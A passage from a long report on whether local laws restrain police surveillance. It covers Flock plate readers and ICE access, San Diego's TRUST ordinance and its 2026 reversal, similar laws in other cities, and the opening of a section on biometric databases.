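Flock eventually built part of the Illinois limit into its software. After 404 Media's reports and a new law in Virginia, the company stopped agencies across the country from searching cameras in Illinois, California and Virginia (404 Media, *Flock Removes States From National Lookup Tool*). This works better than a ban alone because it does not rely on out-of-state officers being honest. But an officer inside Illinois can still run a search as a favour, and the block depends on Flock keeping the setting in place and working.

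### The case for the system

Some police chiefs value the cameras even when their departments have concerns about the vendor, Flock. The Los Angeles department declined to renew its Flock agreement immediately because it was worried about who could access the data. A week later, Fortune (2026) reported, its chief, Jim McDonnell, called plate readers "a very valuable investigative tool" for finding violent offenders and stolen cars. Pflugerville's chief also praised the technology but said the department had lost confidence in Flock.

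Sharing is useful because stolen cars and kidnappers cross city limits. Flock says its technology helps solve more than a million crimes a year, and that in July 2026 it helped police detect over 1,000 missing people and 20,000 stolen cars. Flock's figures don't show how many cases police would have solved without the technology, and UWCHR notes that researchers dispute how effective plate readers are. Even if the figures are right, they support searches for stolen cars and missing people, which a city could allow while refusing immigration searches.

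On immigration, Flock again emphasizes that customers control their data. Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026) states that ICE has no direct access, that customers configure all sharing and that the system has "no hidden back-door access". The claim about direct access does not address indirect access, and the other two are hard to reconcile with what officials in Pflugerville and Mountain View reported about their own settings.

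Flock's better argument is that it is the only major plate reader company without a contract with the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, as a spokesperson said (Wilkins, 2026, *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants*). A city that replaces Flock with a rival may therefore end up with a company that has closer ties to ICE.

### Flock's safeguards and their effect

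Flock has added safeguards since mid-2025, and The Next Web's *Flock Safety cuts data retention to seven days* traces several of them. Flock's chief executive announced the largest set in August 2026 in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026). The ACLU (2026) dismissed most of them as versions of measures that had already failed.

| Date | Safeguard | Remaining gap |
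|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Software blocks searches when the stated reason is a banned one | An officer can state a different reason |
| August 2025 | Federal users lose statewide and national search | Local officers can search for them |
| January 2026 | One switch lets an agency end all its federal sharing | Local officers can still search for federal agents |
| August 2026 | The default storage period falls from 30 days to 7 | Existing customers keep their current period, and any customer can choose another |
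| August 2026 | Cities can restrict outside searches to chosen offences | The limit may again depend on what the searching officer enters |
| By the end of 2026 | Every police search needs a case code | Officers can skip it in an emergency, subject to later review |
| By the end of 2026 | All police customers must use software that flags abnormal searches | Nobody independent has evaluated it, according to the ACLU |

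Officers quickly got around the first safeguard, a text box for entering the reason for a search. The ACLU reports that the system accepted "investigation" and even "hehehe". Flock then replaced the text box with a menu, which the ACLU says just gave officers a list of acceptable answers.

It is not known whether the safeguards have reduced immigration searches. A fall in searches labelled "immigration" could mean that officers ran fewer or that they chose other labels. Flock also says its filter does not log blocked searches on the cameras it protects, so a town could not count the attempts from its own log. Wilkins reported in November 2026 that ICE was increasing its use of the network through local police, but gave no figures over time. The case codes and mandatory flagging are due to take effect by the end of the year.

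Flock says the recent arrests of several officers are a sign that its software for flagging misuse works. More than a third of its customers had voluntarily adopted the software by August 2026. The ACLU replies that, without knowing how many officers misuse the system, nobody can tell whether the software catches 95% of them or 5%. Many of the known cases involved officers using the cameras for personal reasons, such as stalking. A search run for ICE could look much more like normal police work, so the software might be less likely to flag it.

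Cleveland's approach is more likely to work. Its police chief told the council that the department had disabled all searches by outside agencies. If that setting stays in place, outside officers cannot search the department's plate data, whatever reason they give.

### Proposed remedies

Some reformers want a judge to check the reason for a search before it takes place. The Texas Tribune (2026) described a bill that would require police to get a warrant. The requirement would stop an officer from searching as a casual favour, though police would need exceptions for emergencies such as kidnappings. The wording would also matter, because ICE's administrative warrants involve no judge and a rule that covered only searches would not affect hotlist alerts.

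Others want an outside body to review searches afterwards. New York banned formal and informal cooperation with ICE on civil immigration matters from 25 August 2026 and gave enforcement to a new office under the state attorney general. S.T.O.P. (2026) argues that this office can act only on searches it can see, and wants the state to require police to document every search fully. If departments also had to send their logs to the attorney general, oversight would no longer depend on residents filing records requests. An officer could still lie in the log, but an auditor could check a case number against the case file, which isn't possible when the log gives only a word like "investigation".

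The ACLU and S.T.O.P. also want police to delete plate data after 48 hours, with exceptions for evidence. New Hampshire already requires deletion within minutes in most cases. Flock's seven-day default is a much smaller change. According to the company's analysis, over 90% of searches without a full plate happen within a week, so most of those would still succeed. Deletion works regardless of what reason an officer gives or who has access. It can't prevent hotlist alerts, because they occur as the car passes. An agency has to deselect the list to stop those, and EFF warns that someone could later switch it back on.

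Many communities have chosen to end their programmes instead. In October 2026, Cumberland, Rhode Island, voted 6–1 to end its Flock contract, Greenport, New York, decided not to renew, and the sheriff of Custer County, Colorado, dropped plate readers over privacy concerns, according to a tracker by the Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm. San Diego suspended its readers the following month. Members of Congress have introduced or announced bills to restrict or ban plate readers. Until such a law passes, a town that cancels its contract removes only its own cameras, and its residents still drive past those of neighbouring towns and shopping centres.

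## What happened in San Diego over ten years of promises and votes?

San Diego has switched off its streetlight cameras twice, in September 2020 and in November 2026. The first time, no city law governed how the police used them. By the second time, the city had a 2022 ordinance that requires a council vote on surveillance technology. The city has therefore run similar cameras both with and without such a law.

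### Streetlights without a law, 2016 to 2020

In 2016 the city agreed to spend $30 million on the streetlights, which its Sustainability Department, not the police, had proposed. Police didn't realise for more than a year that the roughly 3,000 lights contained cameras, according to a San Diego Union-Tribune history that the Partnership for the Advancement of New Americans (PANA) reposted as *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026). PANA works with immigrants and refugees and campaigned against the cameras. Detectives began using the footage in August 2018, including to investigate a deadly shooting at a fast-food restaurant. The cameras also recorded a sheriff's deputy fatally shooting a fleeing man, and the footage later helped convict the deputy.

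Bowen reported in *Under Pressure From Privacy Advocates, San Diego Mayor Shuts Down Streetlight Cameras* that the cameras had meanwhile failed at their original purpose, never producing valuable data for traffic or transport planning. About six months after detectives started using the footage, the police wrote their own policy on when they could use it. Privacy advocates objected that the city had never publicly debated police use and that the police could not be trusted to regulate themselves.

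In October 2019 three council members called for a moratorium. The Sustainability Department offered a draft council policy on streetlight data in January 2020, but a council committee unanimously rejected it, according to the City of San Diego's *An Ordinance Amending Chapter 5 of the San Diego Municipal Code*. Council member Monica Montgomery argued that a council policy is weaker than an ordinance and harder to enforce. In July the committee backed an ordinance that her office had written.

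In September 2020 the mayor, Kevin Faulconer, proposed extending the streetlight contract and handing the system to the police, which would have ended its use for transport planning. He dropped the request within days and ordered the cameras off until the council passed an ordinance. Faulconer, who supported police use, complained that the council would not approve funds without legislation. The council could therefore limit the system by withholding funds, even without a surveillance law.

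### What the TRUST ordinance requires

The council unanimously backed the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) ordinance in November 2020 (Wray (2020), *San Diego City Council backs surveillance technology ordinances*), but didn't give it final approval until August 2022. Two months before that approval, a grand jury found no valid privacy concerns in police use of the streetlights and recommended restoring it immediately, according to Todd Gloria, Faulconer's successor as mayor (Gloria (2023), *From the Mayor's Desk*).

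The first step below comes from Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026), and the rest follow the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026).

1. A city department decides whether a new tool counts as surveillance technology.
2. If it does, the department holds at least one public meeting in every council district where it plans to use the tool.
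3. The department sends the Privacy Advisory Board an impact report, covering risks, costs and alternatives, and a legally enforceable use policy, which lists the permitted uses.
4. The board can recommend the tool, recommend it with changes, object, or offer no recommendation. If it takes no action within 90 days, the department may go straight to the council.
5. The council votes. To approve the tool, it must find that the benefits outweigh the costs, that civil rights and liberties will be safe, and that no effective alternative would cost less or intrude less.
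6. Each year the department reports on how it used the tool, the board gives advice, and the council decides whether use may continue.

The ordinance combines a pledge to consult an advisory board with a requirement for approval by the council, which can refuse it. The mayor appoints the board's nine unpaid members, and the council confirms them.

Under the ordinance, a department needs council approval to use a technology for any purpose, or in any location, that its use policy doesn't describe. This trigger is much clearer than the one in the 2019 police procedure, which mentioned expansion into new areas. Departments must also list in their annual report any software updates that expanded a tool's capabilities, including vendor updates. Because the report is annual, the council may learn of a new feature months after police have started using it.

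### The first approval and the first breach

The board first met in March 2023. By then the law's one-year deadline for reviewing existing technology was approaching, and the mayor had identified more than 300 items that needed review. The council extended the deadline to four years, until 9 September 2026, in City of San Diego's *Ordinance Number O-21711* (2023). In the meantime, departments could keep using the equipment under existing contracts.

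Police cameras were the first technology to complete the process. On 1 August 2023 the council authorised cameras and plate readers on 500 streetlights, despite the concerns of many activists who had fought the first network, according to Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023). On 14 November it approved a five-year contract with Ubicquia, which supplied the cameras, while Flock Safety provided the plate readers. The San Diego Police Department's *San Diego Police Get Final Approval to Deploy Smart Streetlight* (2023) described nearly eight months of discussion before that approval. The new network had about a sixth as many lights as the old one, but it could read license plates, which the police had ruled out in 2019.

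The system exceeded its approved limits within weeks. Tamrat reported in the San Diego Voice & Viewpoint that outside agencies accessed the plate data nearly 13,000 times without authorisation between 29 December 2023 and 17 January 2024. The agencies included the Border Patrol and ICE, according to The Dispute Index's *San Diego plate reader internal affairs searches and shutoff vote* (2026), a summary of press reports and official statements. Gloria blamed a configuration error and mentioned only agencies "within the state of California". Both accounts could be true if he was counting federal offices in the state. The police chief, Scott Wahl, called it "an honest miss", and the department shut off the access. The city apparently hadn't intended this expansion, so nobody had asked the council to approve it.

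### The exemptions of 2024

In January 2024 the council voted 6–2 to amend the ordinance again. The majority argued that the ordinance forced the city to review uncontroversial systems such as key cards for municipal buildings, Axios (2024) reported. Civil liberties activists agreed that some items could be exempt, but wanted to keep oversight of others, such as police access to ARJIS, a database that the region's law enforcement agencies share.

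The council exempted ARJIS anyway. City of San Diego's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024) also exempts any software that the police use to analyse approved or exempt surveillance technology and its data. This exemption covers far more than key cards. Software that combines plate sightings with emergency calls and police records can reveal things about a person that no single source does, so it can change what a system is used for even if no cameras are added.

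The city also loosened an existing exemption for internal investigations of its staff. The 2023 version covered technology the city used "solely" for that purpose, and the new version dropped that word. The exemption could now arguably cover equipment the city bought for other purposes.

### The board's advice and the police's figures

When the council adopted its fiscal year 2026 budget, it made continued use of the plate readers depend on approval of the annual report, according to Inside San Diego's *City Council to Hold Annual Review of Highly Effective License Plate Reader*. This condition worked much like an expiry clause.

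The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025), dated 5 November, advised the council to stop using plate readers until the police had made the changes it listed. The board found that Flock and the police were "not in compliance with the TRUST Ordinance". It objected mainly to missing oversight rather than proven misuse. The police had no written assurance from Flock that it had followed the use policy, and nobody in the city appeared to review the company's security audits. One audit report had left out privacy altogether. The police had also failed to answer residents' complaints properly. The board warned that the city had no practical, independent way to confirm that outsiders had not accessed its data, which Flock kept on Amazon's servers.

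A week later, the council's Public Safety Committee voted unanimously to disregard the advice, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025). On 9 December, after nearly six hours of debate and public comment, mostly from opponents, the full council voted 5–3 to keep the plate readers and 6–2 to keep the streetlight cameras. It unanimously approved the other 52 police technologies under review.

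The police had reported that the plate readers assisted more than 600 investigations since 2024 and led to more than 420 arrests. They said the readers had also helped officers recover at least 20 guns and $5.8 million in stolen property, including 440 vehicles. They also reported that vehicle theft fell by 20% between 2023 and 2024. Every council member, including those who voted against the technology, accepted that it worked.

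Like Flock's national figures, these don't show how many cases police would have solved anyway. The annual report credited the readers with helping in 11 homicide cases, and the board asked the police how many homicides the city had in a year and whether they were closing more cases than before. The fall in vehicle theft is also weak evidence without a comparison to similar cities that had no plate readers.

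The day after the vote, council president Joe LaCava and his colleague Kent Lee asked the police to consider other vendors, according to Axios' *San Diego leaders push police to seek alternatives to Flock for surveillance* (2025).

### Flock Nova

That same month, the police signed a contract for another Flock product, Flock Nova, without telling the council, the board or the public. Nova lets officers search license plate data, video, emergency calls and police records in one place. The contract also promised "open source intelligence" and data from other police agencies. The first year was free, and each year after that would cost $230,000. The board learned of the deal only when a reporter shared the contract, which Axios had obtained through a public records request for *Scoop* (2026).

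Lieutenant Kristopher McAndrew, who oversees this work for the police, said Nova was exempt because it analysed data from technology the council had already approved. This matches the 2024 exemption for analysis software, though open source intelligence and other agencies' data don't obviously come from San Diego's approved technology. McAndrew also said the police had never activated Nova, would not have fed plate data into it, and had dropped the plan for lack of resources. If the police had started using Nova, they would not have had to tell the public.

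The board's chair, Tim Blood, did not dispute the exemption but asked that board members have a say in close cases, according to Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026). He also believed that the police would need approval if they added data from a covered technology to Nova. The exemption's wording makes that doubtful, since it covers software for analysing such data. Council member Henry Foster III called the use of the exemption "inappropriate".

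The council could have rejected Nova, but the police decided for themselves that the rule didn't apply, as police in New York did with "enhancements". The City Attorney's Office said it advises on exemptions but does not make the final decision.

### The reversal of November 2026

Around June 2026, a majority of the council again voted to continue the Flock contract, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council could cancel Flock contract following alleged SDPD misuse* (2026). On 13 October, council member Stephen Whitburn withdrew his support, which gave opponents a majority, according to McWhinney's *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority* (2026). Eight days later, a council committee voted unanimously to advance a proposal to cancel the contract.

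On 12 November Voice of San Diego revealed that the police had used the plate readers in an internal affairs investigation (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego Police Used Flock to Surveil Officers, Domestic Violence Victim*). An officer had answered a domestic violence call in February 2025 and then begun a sexual relationship with the alleged victim. In August 2025 investigators had both their plates searched to see whether their cars had been near each other. The search found nothing, according to La Prensa San Diego's *Campillo Withdraws Support for SDPD Flock Cameras* (2026).

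The department ran the search as part of an official inquiry, not for an officer's personal use, and said it had used the readers in six such inquiries. It argued that its policy did not limit the readers to criminal investigations. In 2025 the police had described the permitted use as "official law enforcement purposes", which is broad enough to support that reading. But the woman had called the police for help, and they then searched for her car to investigate one of their own officers.

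LaCava moved the annual review forward from December because of the news. On 16 November the council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to withdraw permission for the plate readers. A separate vote to end the streetlight cameras passed 5–2, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). By noon the next day, all but two administrators in the police department had lost access. The city began arranging for Flock to delete the data, except records police had already saved as evidence. Ubicquia agreed to remove the cameras at no cost.

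### Results on the outcome scale

| Expansion | Rule in force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Police use streetlight footage, 2018 | No city law; a police procedure from 2019 | Reversed later, in 2020 |
| Cameras return with plate readers, 2023 | Council approval | Delayed by about three years |
| Outside agencies search plate data, 2023–24 | Council-approved use policy | Reversed later, within three weeks |
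| Internal affairs uses plate data, 2025 | Council-approved use policy | Reversed later, in 2026 |
| Police acquire Flock Nova, 2025 | None, because police judged it exempt | Not restrained |
| Police keep the plate readers, 2025–26 | Yearly council review | Not restrained in 2025; reversed later, in 2026 |

The ordinance caused only part of the three-year delay. The cameras stayed off mainly because Faulconer had ordered them off until the council passed a law, and the council then took almost two years to pass it. The review took about eight months.

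Nova is also hard to classify. The police never used it, which would normally count as "expansion prevented", but they said they were short of resources. The ordinance did not stop them from acquiring it.

### Why the council changed its mind

Three council members who had supported the plate readers in 2025 switched sides in autumn 2026. Whitburn switched first because he feared the data could help federal immigration enforcement. His switch created the majority against Flock a month before the public knew about the internal affairs searches, so those searches cannot have turned the council against it.

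They did make the result more secure. Raul Campillo and Marni von Wilpert withdrew their support after the story broke. In December 2025 Campillo had called giving up the readers "short-sighted" and praised the city's use policy as one of the strongest. He became the sixth opponent on the nine-member council, which gave opponents enough votes to override a mayoral veto. Mayor Gloria then announced that he would not veto a decision to end the contract. If a mayor can veto such a decision, the annual review is weaker than an expiry clause, under which the authority would lapse unless the council renewed it.

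The ordinance guaranteed opponents a public hearing and a vote every year, so they could try again after losing in 2025. It also gave them some of their evidence. The board's memo indicates that the police had disclosed the outside access to plate data in their annual report, and speakers raised it before the December vote. But the Nova contract became public through a records request, and the internal affairs searches through misconduct files that the city had posted.

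Politics probably mattered most. The board's finding of non-compliance, the ordinance's most direct warning, changed nothing in 2025. By the following autumn, President Trump's immigration crackdown and a national backlash against Flock had made the cameras much harder to defend. TRUST SD, a local coalition formed during the fight over the first streetlights, had also kept up the pressure. Campillo had his own political reasons to pay attention to the change in mood, since La Prensa San Diego described him as a front-runner for mayor in 2028.

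The 2020 shutdown supports this explanation. The city had no surveillance ordinance then, but public pressure and a dispute over funding ended police use of the first network after about two years. The second network lasted almost three years under an ordinance. At the November 2026 meeting, the council also renewed permission for dozens of other police technologies, which had attracted far less opposition.

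## Have council-approval laws restrained police surveillance in other cities?

By January 2022, seven California jurisdictions had laws requiring elected officials to vote on surveillance technology. Those officials had permanently rejected one proposal and had never ordered anyone to stop using existing equipment, according to *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022), a fact sheet by advocates who wanted Portland, Oregon, to adopt a similar law. Officials more often changed the conditions of use. In other places, police gained new capabilities without any vote, and in San Francisco, voters loosened the law.

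### The ACLU model bill

Most of these laws derive from a model bill by the ACLU, which began campaigning for surveillance ordinances in 2016. It wanted councils to decide in public on tools that police had often acquired in secret, sometimes with federal money. The ACLU of Massachusetts' version, *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties*, requires a department to get the council's approval before it seeks funds for a new tool, acquires or borrows one, or agrees to share surveillance data. The department also needs approval to use an existing tool for a purpose or in a manner the council hasn't already approved.

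These triggers are broad. The bill's definition of surveillance technology includes software that analyses data from other surveillance tools, the category San Diego exempted in 2024. Each use policy must also explain how the department will bring substantive changes in a tool's functions to the council, which would cover changes made through a vendor's software updates.

To get a tool approved, the department publishes an impact report and a use policy, holds a community meeting within 21 days, and waits at least 45 days for a council hearing. The council may approve the tool only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that civil liberties will be protected, and that the tool will not be used to discriminate or harm some groups more than others.

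For equipment already in use, the department has 120 days to start the same process. The police must stop using it if the council has not approved it within 180 days of receiving the documents, so delay disadvantages the police, as it does under an expiry clause.

Anyone may sue over a violation of the law, and a court can exclude evidence that police obtained by breaking it. An official who knowingly breaks the law commits a crime punishable by up to six months in jail.

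### How the local versions differ

Local surveillance laws require oversight more often than they provide ways to enforce it. Fidler (2020), in *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing*, found that all 14 laws required annual reports. All but one let the council or another body reject a purchase, and all but one let it review policies for both new and existing technology. Only eight gave residents even a limited right to sue. A few months later, DeGroff and Cahn (2021), in *New CCOPS on the Beat*, found that ten of 15 laws allowed residents to sue. Residents usually have to notify the city first and give it time to fix the problem, and Palo Alto, California, rules out lawsuits. *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, found that only three localities let courts exclude evidence.

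Cities also assign the review to different bodies. Oakland has a commission of nine volunteers, at least six of whom must live in the city. Berkeley uses its police oversight board, and San Francisco uses a panel of eight that in 2022 included only one person from outside the city government. All of these bodies are advisory, so a council can ignore their advice, and it often doesn't explain why.

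Every city also has to define surveillance technology. The Belfer Center's *Everything Local Surveillance Laws Are Missing* describes how hard it is to write a definition broad enough to cover future tools but narrow enough for officials to apply. Seattle, Oakland, Berkeley and San Francisco also let departments skip the approval process in urgent circumstances, and EFF warns that such exemptions need narrow wording or they will make the approval requirement ineffective.

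### Compliance and refusals

Fidler found some form of active oversight in seven of the 14 places, on average within two and a half years of the law's passage. Oversight counted as active if officials had carried out at least some of the required steps, whether or not they had limited the police. Four other places were inactive, two had laws too new to judge, and Nashville's public documents were inconclusive. The inactive places were mostly small, and some may have had nothing to review.

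Seattle officials followed the approval process in the city's 2017 surveillance law, and by September 2021 the council had approved eight of the 17 police technologies on the city's list and rejected none. The law strengthened a 2013 requirement that the council approve surveillance purchases. In 2016, reporters had revealed that the police secretly acquired Geofeedia, software for monitoring social media posts and locating the people who wrote them.

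Seattle's review changed some policies. An advisory group asked the city to restrict license plate readers to criminal investigations and to cut data storage from 90 days to 45. The final policy limited access to specific criminal investigations but kept the 90-day storage period.

A council can vote only on the tools brought before it. In 2020 a resident's records request revealed that Seattle detectives had obtained face recognition software from Clearview AI, a company that matches faces against photographs collected from the internet. Investigators concluded that one detective, acting alone, had acquired and used it, and the department issued a reprimand. The problem extends beyond cameras. In *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability*, Young, Katell and Krafft study Seattle's law for lessons about overseeing algorithms, because many surveillance tools contain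 them.

Elected officials rejected about half of one per cent of surveillance proposals, according to a rough estimate based on the California fact sheet. Santa Clara County had introduced use policies covering more than 130 types of technology, and the other six jurisdictions averaged about ten policies each, which makes roughly 190 items in total. The estimate counts one rejection and assumes that nearly all of these items went to a vote. San Diego's later record looks similar, since its council unanimously approved 52 police technologies in December 2025.

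The fact sheet reports that feedback on a draft policy "usually results in several amendments", but it does not count them. It also reports that officials sent several proposals back for more work. Under the model bill, every council would publish yearly totals of requests, approvals, rejections and modifications, which would replace such estimates with real figures.

### Oakland

Oakland's council curbed function creep in 2014, before the city had a surveillance ordinance. The city had planned to use a 2008 federal grant for a surveillance centre to protect its port. By 2013 the plan had grown to link more than 700 cameras across the city with plate readers and gunshot detectors. After months of protest, the council voted to confine the centre to the port and airport and bar it from using face recognition or plate readers. The campaign also led to a permanent Privacy Advisory Commission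 and, in 2018, a surveillance ordinance.

CityLab (2019) suggested that the commission might be the most aggressive of its kind, and it has had some clear results. In 2020 the local chamber of commerce wanted a $75,000 grant for cameras on private property in Chinatown, which would share video with the police. The commission indicated that it couldn't support the grant, the backers withdrew the proposal, and the city spent the money on street lighting. While reviewing a crime analysis tool, commissioners discovered that it could predict where crime would occur. They proposed a ban on predictive policing and biometric surveillance, which the council adopted in January 2021. DeGroff and Cahn report that when the council approved police drones, it limited purchases to models with only permitted capabilities and barred the police from using city funds.

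The commission had far less success with plate readers. It began reviewing them in March 2019 and in February 2021 advised the council to ban them for two years, largely because the police had not carried out regular audits, documented requests for data or submitted annual reports. Commissioners also questioned why the police stored sightings for two years when most searches took place within 48 hours of a sighting. They could find only one case in which a reader had been instrumental in solving a crime.

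The police kept using the readers. In September 2021 the commission's chair, Brian Hofer, sued the city under the ordinance. He alleged that the police had not audited the readers since 2016, had twice flown a drone without an emergency or a report, and had shared data with federal agencies without authorisation. The right to sue did not stop the police from using the readers while the case went on.

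Four months later, the California fact sheet argued that the lack of disciplinary action in the seven jurisdictions suggested that staff were following the rules. It drew on an analysis by Secure Justice, which Hofer runs and which was also a plaintiff in the Oakland lawsuit. The lawsuit supports another explanation, that staff broke the rules and nobody punished them. Missing audits make this more likely, because officials can't discipline an officer for misuse they never discover.

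In December 2025 Oakland's council approved a contract with Flock against the commission's advice. The commission still had some influence. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board noted that Oakland approved the contract only after significant amendments.

### San Francisco

San Francisco's supervisors, who act as its city council, voted 10 to 1 in 2019 to adopt their ordinance. The ordinance requires their approval for surveillance technology and bans police use of face recognition, the first such ban in an American city. The police had not proposed using face recognition, according to the fact sheet, so the ban blocked only a possible expansion. The ban did not end all use. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies to run face recognition searches for them, the same kind of indirect access that defeated limits on plate reader data.

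The rest of the law took effect slowly. Fidler found in 2020 that the city had carried out only the reporting requirements. A city survey listed more than 180 technologies, but officials later generally agreed that the ordinance had never covered dozens of them.

In March 2024 San Francisco voters passed Proposition E, which loosened police rules. The police may now use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before they submit a policy for it to the supervisors. The supervisors can still object, but they will have less bargaining power because the police will already have trained officers on the tool and will have arrests to cite in its favour.

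The ballot consulted the public in the most formal way possible and, as in Volokh's imaginary electorate, the majority favoured expansion.

### New Orleans

In December 2020 New Orleans banned police use of face recognition, predictive policing, software that tracks people by their characteristics, and devices that imitate cell towers to locate phones. The council removed a part of the original bill that would have created an approval and reporting process for surveillance technology in general. It also let the police use face recognition results from others.

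DeGroff and Cahn list 13 bans on face recognition, seven of which make an exception for information that police get from third parties. They warned that if businesses and residents regularly supplied face recognition evidence, police could end up using the technology more than they did before the bans.

New Orleans weakened its ban in 2022, when the council allowed police to use face recognition to investigate violent crimes. In May 2025 The Washington Post reported that, since early 2023, officers had received live alerts on their phones when software run by Project NOLA, a private non-profit camera network, matched a passer-by's face to a watchlist. The 2022 rules allowed searches for particular suspects, but not continuous scanning of everyone who passed a camera. The police had also left the resulting arrests out of the reports they were required to give the council.

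The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had paused the automatic alerts in April 2025, so the result at that point was "reversed later". But the pause was a police decision that the police could undo, and the council had never voted on the alerts.

The model bill might have revealed this expansion earlier, because it requires a vote before a department enters an agreement with "any other person or entity" to use surveillance technology or data. That wording would include a private network. An informal arrangement between the network and individual officers could still have gone unnoticed.

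### New York City

New York's law gives the council no vote on surveillance tools. Fidler explains that, because of how the city's government is designed, the council can require the police to disclose their tools but can't control them further. The police must publish a policy for each tool and accept comments, but they then decide whether to go ahead. The law also gives residents no right to sue.

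The police published their first draft policies in early 2021 and invited written comments, but scheduled no public meetings. In 2022 the city's inspector general for the police criticised the policies for relying on generic language. The dispute over "enhancements" and the inspector general's 2024 review followed. The council tightened the disclosure rules in 2025, but it still can't reject a tool.

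The law has helped outsiders to challenge the police. Its definition of a new technology allowed the Legal Aid Society to argue that the police were misclassifying devices, and gave the inspector general a standard to apply. The later comment period for subway gun scanners also suggests that criticism affected how the police handled disclosure, though there is little sign that it affected which tools they used.

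### Results on the outcome scale

| City and expansion | Rule in force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oakland: port surveillance centre extended across the city, 2013–14 | Ordinary council vote, before the ordinance | Narrowed |
| Oakland: Chinatown cameras linked to police, 2020–21 | Commission review and council approval | Prevented |
| Oakland: plate readers used without the required audits, 2019–21 | Commission review and council approval | Not restrained |
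| Oakland: Flock contract, 2025 | Commission review and council approval | Narrowed |
| San Francisco: police face recognition, 2019–24 | Ban | Narrowed to requests through other agencies |
| San Francisco: new police tools since 2024 | Approval after up to a year of use | Not restrained during that year |
| New Orleans: live face recognition alerts, 2023–25 | Partial ban with no council vote on new tools | Reversed later, by the police |
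| New York: new police tools since 2020 | Disclosure only | Not restrained |

Oakland has the best record of the four cities and is the only one with both an independent commission and a council vote before use begins. The effect of that design is hard to separate from the effect of the people involved. Oakland's activists narrowed the port project before the commission or the vote requirement existed, and Hofer went from opposing that project to chairing the commission and suing the city.

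### The defenders' case

Supporters of these laws argue that review improves policies and brings hidden systems into public view. They don't usually claim that councils reject many tools. Michael Ford, who manages parking programmes for Oakland, said in the fact sheet that the process prompted his staff and vendors to "address areas we might have overlooked". Darren Pytel, the police chief in Davis, California, said the real goal was disclosure and that the council had approved most of what his department requested.

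The disclosures can be substantial. In 2020 Cambridge, Massachusetts, published a 62-page report on more than 40 technologies in 23 city departments, including 26 that the police used. Seattle's review revealed that the city's transport department was tracking wireless signals from phones and cars to manage traffic, which at least one member of the advisory group had not known.

But in these cases the departments were reporting on themselves. Journalists and a records request exposed the most serious breaches in Seattle, and it took a lawsuit to press the complaints about Oakland's audits. Disclosure also restrains a department only if someone responds. In Seattle, an average of nine members of the public commented on each technology, and the city found that few of them came from the communities most exposed to surveillance.

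Some apparent successes may also have other causes. At a 2020 meeting of Oakland's commission, a resident pointed out that police had used phone-tracking devices dozens of times in 2007 but only three times since the ordinance passed. But Fidler notes that federal courts had meanwhile begun to rule consistently that police need a warrant for such devices.

Southerland (2023), in *The Master's Tools and a Mission*, wants to abolish police surveillance technologies and finds "significant shortcomings" in council-approval ordinances, but still counts them among the tools that opponents should use. Other opponents of police surveillance disagree, arguing that a council vote gives it a legitimacy it would otherwise lack. Their objection has some force because councils rarely refuse approval, and a department with an approved policy can answer its critics by pointing to the vote.

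### The objection about cost and delay

Police and other officials object that the laws slow them down and take up staff time. According to the fact sheet, there was no evidence of undue burden or higher staffing costs in the seven California jurisdictions. In Santa Clara County, which had introduced the most use policies of the seven, no department had formally asked for relief or extra staff. This evidence comes from supporters of the laws, and departments may have been burdened without making a formal request.

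Seattle's experience supports the objection more strongly. The approved policy for plate readers on patrol cars was 353 pages long, including public comments and supporting documents. Four years after the law passed, the council had approved fewer than half of the police technologies on its list. San Diego's council also had to extend its deadline for existing equipment.

However, police usually kept using existing equipment during slow reviews. Oakland's officers used plate readers throughout the commission's two-year review, and Seattle's existing systems generally stayed in use while awaiting review. Much of the work fell to unpaid reviewers, who had to read hundreds of technical pages for each tool. Seattle's advisory group therefore relied heavily on one member, from the ACLU of Washington, who had the expertise to interpret the documents.

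The objection is stronger for a new tool, because police can't use it until the council votes. San Francisco responded by letting police start using new tools before the vote. A city could instead set a deadline for the council to decide, with an exemption for real emergencies. The rule for what happens after the deadline would then matter more than the deadline's length. EFF wants use to stop unless the council approves it, which gives police a reason to submit complete documents on time, whereas they would benefit from delay if use could continue by default.

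A city may not need a surveillance ordinance to refuse surveillance technology, either. When Oakland passed its ordinance, Ozer, the technology and civil liberties director of the ACLU of California, noted that Alameda, San Pablo and Culver City had recently turned down contracts for license plate readers from a company that shared data with ICE. None of the three was on Fidler's 2020 list of places with surveillance ordinances. They refused through ordinary local politics, on an issue their residents already cared about.

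## Have biometric databases kept to their original purpose?

Biometric databases identify people by physical features such as fingerprints, faces or DNA. Governments often run them under statutes that fix their purpose, which is a firmer limit than most of the promises American cities made about cameras. Yet the European Union's fingerprint database for asylum claims (Eurodac), India's identity system (Aadhaar) and the UK's national DNA database have all expanded to new uses or groups of people. Courts forced cutbacks to Aadhaar and the DNA database, but India's government later reversed part of the cutback to Aadhaar.

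### Eurodac

Under EU rules, one member state is responsible for each asylum claim, often the state through which the applicant entered. The EU created Eurodac in Regulation 2725/2000 to help identify that state. National authorities take the fingerprints of people aged 14 or over who claim asylum or cross the border irregularly. The central system compares them with fingerprints from other states, and a match shows that another state has already recorded the person. The regulation allowed states to process Eurodac data only to help determine which state was responsible for a claim.

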